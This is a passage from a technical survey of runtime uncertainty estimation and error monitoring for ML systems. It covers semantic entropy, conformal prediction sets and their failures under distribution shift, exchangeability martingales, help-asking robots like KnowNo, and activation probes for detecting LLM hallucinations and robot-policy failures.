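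If engineers can measure the conditions that damage calibration, they can feed those measurements into the confidence estimate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes, including rain, fog, sun angle and lighting. A Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities linking causes to effects, combines these with uncertainty about the model and its data. As sensor readings arrive, the network updates both the expected performance of the object detector and the variance of that estimate. Fog can then lower the confidence estimate even if the detector's own score stays high. But the method covers only the causes the analysis identified, so it shares the main weakness of a written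 operational design domain (ODD).

### Language models

A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer) = Π_t p(token_t | question and earlier tokens)

The probability a language model assigns to its answer takes almost no computation to obtain for anyone with access to the model's probabilities, but it measures how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. A model asked for the capital of France might split its probability equally between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Each wording would then have a probability of a third, even though all three give the same answer.

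Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. This *stated confidence* is easy for people to read and doesn't require access to the probabilities. But an answer such as "90%" is itself generated text, which the model may produce because confident phrasing is common in its training data. Kirchhof and colleagues add that readers may take words such as "perhaps" to mean something the model's behaviour doesn't warrant. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) compared stated confidence with accuracy on short factual questions and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence.

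*Semantic entropy* measures how much a system's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If ten answers use five different wordings, twice each, but all give the year 1912, the entropy is 2.3 bits over wordings and zero over meanings. If five answers give 1912 and five give 1915, the semantic entropy is one bit.

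Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They used AUROC to measure how well each signal gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy based on token probabilities | 69% |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 70% |
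| Semantic entropy | 79% |

Counting meanings clearly helped, though semantic entropy still gave a right answer a higher uncertainty score than a wrong one about one time in five. The tests used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind current ones, so the ranking of methods is probably more informative than the exact figures. The method is also slow, because the system has to generate perhaps ten answers and compare them before it can warn anyone about the first. Some researchers avoid that delay by training probes to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

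A model's answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous, even when the model knows the facts. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. A model could have learned every release date correctly and still give different answers. In one collection of real search queries, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous in some way. This uncertainty looks aleatoric, since the question as written doesn't determine the answer, but one follow-up question would remove it. If an alarm displayed only "uncertain", the user would have to work out whether to distrust the model or rephrase the question.

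Errors that a model repeats consistently are harder to detect. If a model has learned a false date, it may give that date in all ten answers, and the semantic entropy will be zero. Sampling more answers wouldn't help. An ensemble has the same problem when its networks share a mistake.

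## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

A semantic entropy of one bit is a sign of doubt, but a user can't tell from it how often answers with that score are wrong. *Conformal prediction* turns almost any uncertainty score into a statement with a known error rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, who pioneered it in the 1990s. The system gives a *prediction set*, a set of candidate answers, instead of a single answer. *Coverage* is the long-run share of these sets that contain the true answer, and designers choose its level in advance, for example 90%. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever a set contains more than one candidate.

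### The algorithm

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a trained model and a *calibration set* of n labelled examples that the model did not train on. For a classifier, it has four steps:

1. Choose a *nonconformity score* S(x, y), which should be larger the worse label y fits input x. A simple choice is 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the model's softmax probability for y.
2. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true label.
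3. Choose a permitted error rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set contains all labels whose scores are at or below the threshold.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new input counts as one more example. If n is 10 and α is 10%, using n would give the ninth smallest score and coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The corrected formula gives the tenth smallest score and coverage of 91%. If k is larger than n, no kth smallest score exists, so the set must include every label. With α at 10%, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

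With 99 calibration examples and α at 10%, k is 90. Suppose that the 90th smallest score is 0.85. A label then enters the set if its probability is at least 0.15. A classifier that labels strips of tarmac as runway, taxiway or road might give these outputs:

| Runway | Taxiway | Road | True label | Prediction set | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Runway | Runway | No |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Taxiway | Runway, taxiway, road | Yes |
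| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Taxiway | Runway | No |

In the last row, the model is confidently wrong, and the set contains only a wrong label, so the operator gets no warning. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows the set to miss the correct label in up to 10% of cases, because all of those misses can be of this kind.

The 90% also applies to all sets together, not to single-label sets alone. Suppose half of all images produce a single label, which raises no alarm, and the larger sets always contain the true label. The errors, which make up 10% of all images, then all occur in the single-label sets, so 20% of the answers given without an alarm are wrong.

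### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the data does not change when their order is shuffled. For example, independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If the 99 calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, so are their 100 scores. Leaving ties aside, the new example's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

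The true label enters the set if its score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. If the new score ranks 90th or lower among all 100, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so the label enters. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, so the label stays out. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. In general, without ties,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

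This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but it needs larger sets to achieve it.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, but a team has only one calibration set. With 99 calibration examples, a team's actual coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Hullman and colleagues note that the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many examples would roughly halve it.

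### Coverage on average and coverage in fog

The guarantee concerns *marginal coverage*, an average over all inputs. *Conditional coverage* would require the same level for each particular input x:

marginal: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

Here C(X) is the prediction set for input X, and Y is the true answer. Suppose that 95% of images are clear and 5% are foggy, both in calibration and in use. If coverage is 93% in clear weather and 33% in fog, overall coverage is

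0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33% = 90%

so the guarantee holds exactly, although two sets in three are wrong in fog. A pilot in fog needs the 33%. Hullman and colleagues find that applied papers sometimes describe conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty, which confuses the two kinds of coverage.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage and still give useful prediction sets. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier theorem about predicting a numerical quantity. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. This is because a finite sample can't rule out an abrupt change in the relation between inputs and answers at that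 exact input.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage reach 1 − α in every group making up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to set the overall error rate to αδ. Even if every error fell in one group of size δ, the error rate in that group would be αδ/δ, or α. But for 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this means 99.5% intervals for everyone, which are generally very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

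Guarantees become possible again if engineers name the groups beforehand. They could calibrate separately for clear and foggy images if a sensor can distinguish them. Separate calibration takes more data. Only about five of 100 calibration images would be foggy, and with fewer than nine foggy images, the prediction sets for fog would have to contain every label. The guarantees also wouldn't cover conditions that nobody named.

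### When conditions change

So far we have assumed that fog is rare but present in the calibration data. If those data contain no fog, new foggy images are not exchangeable with the calibration images, and the rank argument fails. This is the central difficulty in using conformal prediction to warn of unfamiliar conditions, because the guarantee doesn't hold in those conditions.

Tibshirani and colleagues measured how much coverage falls when the distribution of inputs changes, using 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They calibrated 90% intervals and tested them on two sets of new records, repeating this over 5,000 random splits of the data. Coverage averaged 90.2% on test records from the same distribution as the calibration records. It averaged 82.2% on test records sampled so that some input values became more common, although the relation between inputs and noise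 had not changed.

Losses can be far larger with images. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports results for thresholds calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs and applied to damaged ones. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Damage | Severity (of 5) | Set contains true label | Set is empty | Set has only wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
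| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

As the images get worse, the sets can become empty instead of growing, because with 1,000 possible labels the model can spread its probability so thinly that no label reaches the threshold. A monitor that raises an alarm only for sets of two or more labels would raise no alarm for three-quarters of the images with the worst contrast, so an empty set should count as an alarm too. Even then, 19% of the images with the worst contrast would produce a set containing only wrong labels, and if such a set holds just one label, nothing distinguishes it from a good answer.

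The loss of coverage varies widely. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found coverage below its 90% target on nearly all of its altered ImageNet test sets. Smaller networks with the simplest score missed the target even when the images were only mildly altered, while larger networks with a more adaptive score often stayed within a few points of it up to severity 3. In *Beyond Confidence* (2025), coverage on ImageNet was still 91.1% in simulated heavy fog, but it fell gradually under rain, snow and motion blur.

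These results are compatible, because coverage after a shift is the share of new true-label scores that fall below the old threshold. If fog barely changes those scores, coverage stays about the same. But engineers can find this out only by testing in fog, and the guarantee was supposed to make such testing unnecessary. If the image shows something that isn't on the list of labels, no prediction set can contain the true answer.

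### Repairing the sets

Engineers can restore coverage under some shifts, but each method needs information that may be missing during operation.

If only the frequencies of inputs have changed, Tibshirani and colleagues reweight the calibration examples so that they resemble the new conditions. Each example gets a weight proportional to

w(x) = (probability density of x in the new conditions) / (density of x in calibration)

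and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. In the wing-section test, this raised coverage from 82.2% back to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. In practice, engineers must estimate the weights from a large number of unlabelled new inputs.

Reweighting also makes less use of the data. Suppose that 5 of 100 calibration images are foggy and the aircraft moves to a region where half of all images are. Foggy images then get a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and clear ones a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

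(Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 19 here, so most of the calibration set has gone to waste. If no calibration image was foggy, there is nothing to reweight.

Another approach is to widen the sets in advance by assuming a limit on how far conditions will shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared five such methods on images with noise, motion blur and fog. All five kept coverage higher than ordinary split conformal prediction, which failed throughout. But someone has to choose the limit beforehand. A generous limit makes the sets larger even when conditions haven't shifted, and a severe enough shift exceeds any fixed limit.

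*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about the shift and instead learns from its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate α_t, which they update after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

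The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so there can be no miss and α_t cannot fall further. If it rises above 1, the set is empty, so there must be a miss and α_t falls. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each update adds γ(α − err_t), the total of these differences has to stay small as well, which gives

|average error over T predictions − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

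With the settings above and α_1 = 0.1, the right side is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the average error can be up to 18 percentage points from its target, and after 10,000 it is within 2 points.

This guarantee holds however the data change, but it implies little about any particular prediction. A method that gave every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also meet the 90% target. Adaptation also takes time, since halving the working rate from 0.1 to 0.05 takes at least 12 misses.

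The method also requires the true answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, where the answer arrives the next day. When they held the working rate at 10%, coverage for some stocks strayed far from 90%, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90%. A landing aircraft gets no such feedback on its runway detector. Engineers could work out the true answers afterwards from recorded positions and adjust the threshold between flights, but that would be too late for the first approach in fog.

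*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that does not need true answers. In tests on 19 kinds of image damage, the method nearly always recovered the desired coverage under milder shifts and often did under severe ones. These results do not guarantee coverage for untested kinds of damage.

### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor can test whether exchangeability still holds and raise an alarm when it doesn't, rather than repair the sets. The tests use *conformal p-values*. The p-value of a new example is the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, successive p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If new examples are stranger than the calibration examples, small p-values become too common.

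Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. One of the permitted bets multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1.5 − p

so that a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. While the data are exchangeable, the average factor is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. A process with this property is a *martingale*. If the gambler gets rich anyway, something has changed. For any threshold c,

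P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

so an alarm at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of *ever* being false, however long the monitor runs. The CUSUM test described earlier, by contrast, is certain to give a false alarm eventually. If every new p-value were 0.1, the martingale would sound the alarm at the 14th example.

In real data the evidence builds up more slowly. Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With the false-alarm limit at 1%, ordinary conformal martingales took 115 to 192 examples on average to detect the change. A method that tracked coverage errors directly took 475 to 813 with the same limit. Developers who can tolerate occasional false alarms can use a related rule that limits only how often they occur and is somewhat faster. *Betting on Moments* (2026) develops newer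 betting strategies meant to warn as early as possible, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such tests to decide when a model needs retraining.

A martingale alarm means that the data have changed, which may be harmless. In one test on the medical data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs in a way that *raised* the coverage of the ordinary prediction sets, and the ordinary martingale sounded the alarm regardless. Their remedy is to run two martingales. One examines only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, the other starts reweighting the calibration data to allow for it. The weighted martingale raises an alarm only if the reweighted data still don't fit. Together they suggest a diagnosis:

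| Martingale on inputs alone | Weighted martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | The inputs have changed, but reweighting can compensate |
| Rises | Alarm | The inputs have changed too much to reweight |
| Stays low | Alarm | The relation between inputs and answers has changed |

On small photographs, slight brightening triggered an alarm from the ordinary martingale but not from the weighted one. The weighted martingale did raise an alarm when 70% of the images were severely brightened.

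The weighted martingale needs true answers to compute its scores, so a landing aircraft could run only the martingale that examines inputs. Video is a problem for martingales, as it is for CUSUM, because the frames of one approach resemble one another. Even on an ordinary day, they are not exchangeable with calibration images from many airports, so a martingale updated frame by frame could correctly detect a violation of exchangeability that has nothing to do with danger. Treating each approach as a single example would avoid this, but a warning would then take many flights.

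### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot following spoken or written instructions should ask a person for help. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probabilities for the five answer letters are the scores. If the prediction set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the options in the set and asks them to choose.

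If the prediction set contains the right option, the robot either takes it or learns it from the person, so it can choose wrongly only when the right option is missing. With 85% coverage, the robot will therefore choose correctly in at least 85% of scenarios like those used for calibration.

Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 labelled scenarios. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they calibrate for higher coverage than they guarantee, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability. By their formula, guaranteeing 85% coverage requires calibrating for about 89%.

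Multi-step tasks break the exchangeability assumption, since each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. If that step passes the threshold, all the others do too, so the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time.

They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help, in two settings with real hardware.

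| Task | Promised success | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requests | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

The plans met the guaranteed rates, but in the kitchen the robot did not complete every task it had planned correctly. The guarantee covers only the choice of step. It assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, can carry out the step, and gets a truthful answer from the person.

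The robot also needed frequent help to succeed. In the sorting task, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, planning in the kitchen scenarios still met its target, but the rate of help requests rose from 67% to 86%. Many requests were unavoidable because the instructions were ambiguous. The guarantee also covers all errors equally, so the permitted 15% could include putting the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

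Later work tries to reduce the interruptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) further trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, which lowered the rate of help requests in its tests. In *CovNav* (2026), a robot searching for an object uses conformal prediction to switch from quick answers to slower reasoning, so it can handle uncertainty without asking a person.

Newer robots often use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models have no short list of options from which to form a prediction set. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) instead used conformal calibration to set a threshold on such a model's uncertainty, aiming to miss no more than 20% of the steps at which the model needed help. The conformal guarantee limits only these misses, and the rate of false alarms depends on the quality of the uncertainty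 score. In familiar conditions, a threshold on entropy caught 82% of the steps, as intended, but only 32% of its requests for help were justified. A small network trained to recognise how uncertainty develops over a movement caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were justified.

When Karli and colleagues moved the objects and added new ones, two of the conformal thresholds had 45% accuracy and 45% precision. A monitor that always asked for help would also have equal accuracy and precision, both matching the share of cases that need help.

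*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) applies the guarantee to whole tasks. The robot acts when its predicted error is below a threshold and otherwise asks an expert, which in these simulated tests is another trained model. To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run the robot on calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures. They accept a candidate only if a robot that failed at the maximum permitted rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Suppose that this rate is 20%, and that they test ten candidates on 100 calibration tasks and allow a 10% chance of accepting at least one bad candidate. Each candidate then has to pass at the 1% level, which means at most 10 failures. Among the accepted candidates, they choose the one with which the robot asks for help least often.

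The robot met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, and in the twelfth it succeeded on 78.9% of tasks against a target of 80%. But the targets for long tasks were modest. With one model, the target was 40%, and the robot succeeded on 43% of long tasks while asking for help at 66% of its decisions. Using the learned score to choose when to ask did help. It gave an average success rate of 72.0% across four groups of tasks, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked equally often at random moments.

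The robot also stores the expert's corrections and uses them later, and over successive rounds it succeeded more often and needed less help. But each addition changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate after every update, using new tasks drawn from the conditions where the robot will work next.

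## Reading a model's internal states

Before a neural network produces an output, its layers compute thousands of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A monitor can read these with little extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. One family of monitors records which activations occurred on training examples that the network got right, and flags any activations outside that record. Another learns from labelled successes and failures which activations tend to accompany errors.

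### Recording what occurred in training

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) reduced each activation to a single bit. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. The bit for such a neuron is 1 if its output is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a layer with outputs of 2.1, 0, 0.4 and 0 has the pattern 1010.

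After training, the researchers ran the training images through the network again. For each class c, they stored the set Z_c of patterns that appeared when the network classified an image of that class correctly. During operation, the monitor looks at the class the network has chosen and accepts the new pattern p if

min H(p, p′) ≤ γ, over all stored patterns p′ in Z_c

Here H is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and γ is a tolerance. If 1010 is the only stored pattern, 0110 differs from it in two positions. The monitor flags 0110 if γ is 1 and accepts it if γ is 2.

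Without any tolerance, the monitor would reject many ordinary images, because even 21 neurons can form about two million patterns and the training images produce only some of them. With a tolerance of 3, each stored pattern covers 1,562 patterns, including itself. Cheng and colleagues raise the tolerance step by step on labelled validation images until an alarm is reasonably likely to mean an error. Their storage method can handle only about 200 neurons, so in larger layers they monitor the neurons that most influence the chosen class.

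Tests of the monitor used handwritten digits and traffic signs, under the same conditions as in training. The counts below are converted from the published percentages.

| Test | Tolerance | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10,000 images, 119 errors) | 0 | 766 | 82 |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 |
| Stop signs (240 images) | 0 | 79 | 8 |
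| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 7 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 6 |

With a tolerance of 3, the traffic-sign monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those, far above its overall error rate of 3.27%. However, the 54.54% may represent only six of eleven flagged images, because the researchers built this monitor for the stop sign only, and the smallest number of images that fits all their percentages is 240. On the digits, the monitor with the highest tolerance missed 100 of the 119 errors, and only 32% of the images it flagged were misclassified.

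Cheng and colleagues stress that an alarm always means the flagged pattern did not occur in training, even approximately. This guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. An alarm does not mean the input was misclassified, though, and five of the eleven flagged stop-sign images were classified correctly.

An on/off pattern ignores how large an activation is, so 0.1 and 40 look the same. The *box* method keeps this information by storing the lowest and highest value of each neuron on correct training examples. It accepts an input if

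l_i ≤ h_i ≤ u_i for every neuron i

where h_i is the new activation and l_i and u_i are the stored limits. The check is fast, but it treats each neuron separately. Suppose that two neurons each ranged from 0 to 10 in training, but one was always at zero when the other was active. An input that sets both to 9 is inside the box even though nothing like it occurred. The on/off monitor would flag it at zero tolerance, as would a Mahalanobis distance with a suitable threshold. Dario and colleagues, whose activation monitor was the most precise of the three on their runway detector, mention hybrid monitors that combine boxes with Gaussian models of the activations.

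### Training a probe on errors

These monitors learn only what success looks like. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, in this case whether the model's answer is wrong. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the vector of activations at one place in the network, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for errors and low for correct answers. With h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 1 and the estimated probability of an error is 73%.

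A language model computes a new vector at every layer for every token, so designers have to choose which vectors to read. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared layers and tokens in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Middle and later layers usually worked best. The strongest signal came from the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the answer tokens raised its AUROC from 71% to 85% on trivia questions and from 74% to 92% on mathematics.

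This method requires finding the answer within the response, and Orgad and colleagues used a language model to do this. A probe on the last token of the question avoids this step and can warn before the model has written anything. It reached 76% on the same trivia questions.

Running a linear probe takes very little computation. A model with 70 billion parameters may have 8,192 activations per layer for each token, so a probe on one layer needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 70 billion. Most of the work is in labeling the training data, because someone has to determine which answers were wrong.

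Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, do without such labels. For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute the semantic entropy, and train a probe to predict from the activations of a single answer whether that entropy is high or low. During operation, the model has to write only one answer. To check the probe, they took a set of trivia questions and added passages containing the answers to the prompts. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell by 73%, and the probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had never trained on questions with passages.

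The probe was still worse at detecting errors than the full method with ten samples. It also inherits that method's failure to detect wrong answers that a model repeats every time.

### Flagging invented names as a model writes

Most of these tests used short answers with one fact each. In a long answer, true and false details are mixed, and the reader can't tell from a single score for the whole text which ones to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model produces it. They focused on *entities*, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

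Models wrote long factual answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each entity in them by searching the web for evidence. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Using the highest score also matters in training, because perhaps only the last digits of "born in 2002" are wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to flag "born".

They also trained *LoRA probes*, which add small trainable components to the model itself. These detect more errors than linear probes but, unlike linear probes, can change what the model writes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The medical and mathematics questions did not appear in the probes' training data.

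| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 71% | 71% | 87% | 90% |
| Long medical answers | 65% | 60% | 87% | 91% |
| Short trivia answers | 84% | 81% | 95% | 98% |
| Mathematics | 69% | 79% | 86% | 88% |

The linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities in long factual answers at a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If one entity in ten were invented, about 42% of the entities it flagged would be inventions. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers inserted false details into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

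Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer midway and replace it with "I don't know". This reduced the number of false answers, but a meaningful reduction also meant losing about half of the correct ones. A probe for entities can also miss errors in which every name is real but the stated relation between them is false.

### Whether activations reveal what outputs hide

The table seems to show that activations contain information about errors that is missing from the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues found more direct evidence by sampling 30 answers to each question and having a probe choose among them. On some groups of trivia questions that the model mostly answered wrongly, the probe's choices were 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those made by ordinary methods. Choosing the most frequent answer could not have produced this gain, because the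 right answer was in the minority.

But these comparisons give the probes an advantage, because they learn from thousands of labelled errors while an entropy score learns from none. Even so, Obeso and colleagues found that plain token entropy did better than the linear probe on trivia for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 94% against 92%.

Errors that a model repeats consistently are hard to detect from its activations. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers over repeated sampling. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUROCs of 84% to 90%, but the figure was only 59% to 67% for questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Operators would most want help from the activations in these cases, because the outputs show little sign of the error.

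It is also unclear whether a probe detects gaps in the knowledge of the model that wrote the text or of the model reading it. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read text written by another, its LoRA probe typically lost only 2 to 4 points of AUROC. Larger models made better detectors, and text from smaller models was easier to check. This suggests that much of the signal is the reading model's assessment of the text rather than uncertainty in the model that wrote it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) builds on this by using a separate "observer" model to check whether answers agree with supplied documents. Such a monitor can check the output of a commercial model whose activations are inaccessible, although running the observer adds expense.

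Benchmarks can exaggerate all of these results. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. In four of the collections, differences in wording revealed which answers were right. On one of these, HaluEval, a score that compared words and used no model activations reached an AUROC of 98%.

The other two collections used free-form answers written by models. On one, two probes trained on labelled errors reached about 91%, while methods without such labels, including semantic entropy probes, scored close to chance. On the other, RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 43% and 57%.

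*Grounding Probes* reports much better detection on RAGTruth, with a score of 0.86 averaged across task types. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of the 500 RAGTruth examples they used, whereas *Grounding Probes* used the dataset's own training split. But 400 examples were enough for Hussain and Kantarcioglu to get good results on their other dataset, so this can't be the whole explanation.

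### Watching a robot's policy

The advantage of a probe that needs little computation is clearer in robots, which have no time to sample ten actions before each movement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. A small network computes a failure score from the final-layer activations at each step, and a conformal threshold limits how often successful attempts set off the alarm. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. Across four simulated settings, its average AUROC on tasks absent from its training was 78.0%, compared with 73.9% for nearest-neighbour distance between activations. The best output-based score that applied in all four settings reached 70.8% and required ten sampled actions per step.

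SAFE labels each training attempt as a whole, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the successful grasp is labelled a failure too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels to train a detector to give failed attempts a higher peak score than successful ones. It also finds the point in each failed attempt where the score rises most sharply, and trains the detector to score higher on average after that point than before it. The detector can therefore learn roughly when an attempt went wrong without anyone marking the moment.

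They tested both detectors on a real robot arm. Each figure is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm.

| Detector | Cube tasks, seen in training | Cube tasks, new | Kitchen tasks, seen in training | Kitchen tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | 99.2% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| Park and colleagues | 96.6% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

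SAFE lost almost 20 points on the new cube tasks but did better on the new kitchen tasks than on the old ones, so a single test is weak evidence of how a detector will transfer. The newer method also dropped on a simulated benchmark, from 85.6% on familiar tasks to 71.3% on new ones, barely ahead of a nearest-neighbour score at 70.4%.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, do without failed attempts altogether. They train a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate the share of the task that remains, which falls steadily from 1 to 0. If μ is the average length of a successful attempt and r_t is the probe's estimate at time t, the alarm score is

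s_t = r_t − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful attempts take 20 seconds on average, so half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates at that point that 0.8 of the task remains, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the robot is behind schedule. The score also depends directly on elapsed time. After 30 seconds it is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that nothing remains, so some of the method's success may come from detecting that an attempt has run long.

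Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several kinds of monitor in simulation, first with all six tasks in the training data and then with three left out. They used AUROC to measure how well each monitor told failed attempts from successful ones.

| Monitor | What it reads | All tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Activations | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | Activations, with labelled failures | 93.0% | 89.6% |
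| ACE | Uncertainty in the planned actions | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| logpZO | Novelty of the activations | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| logpO | Novelty of the camera images | 88.1% | 66.7% |

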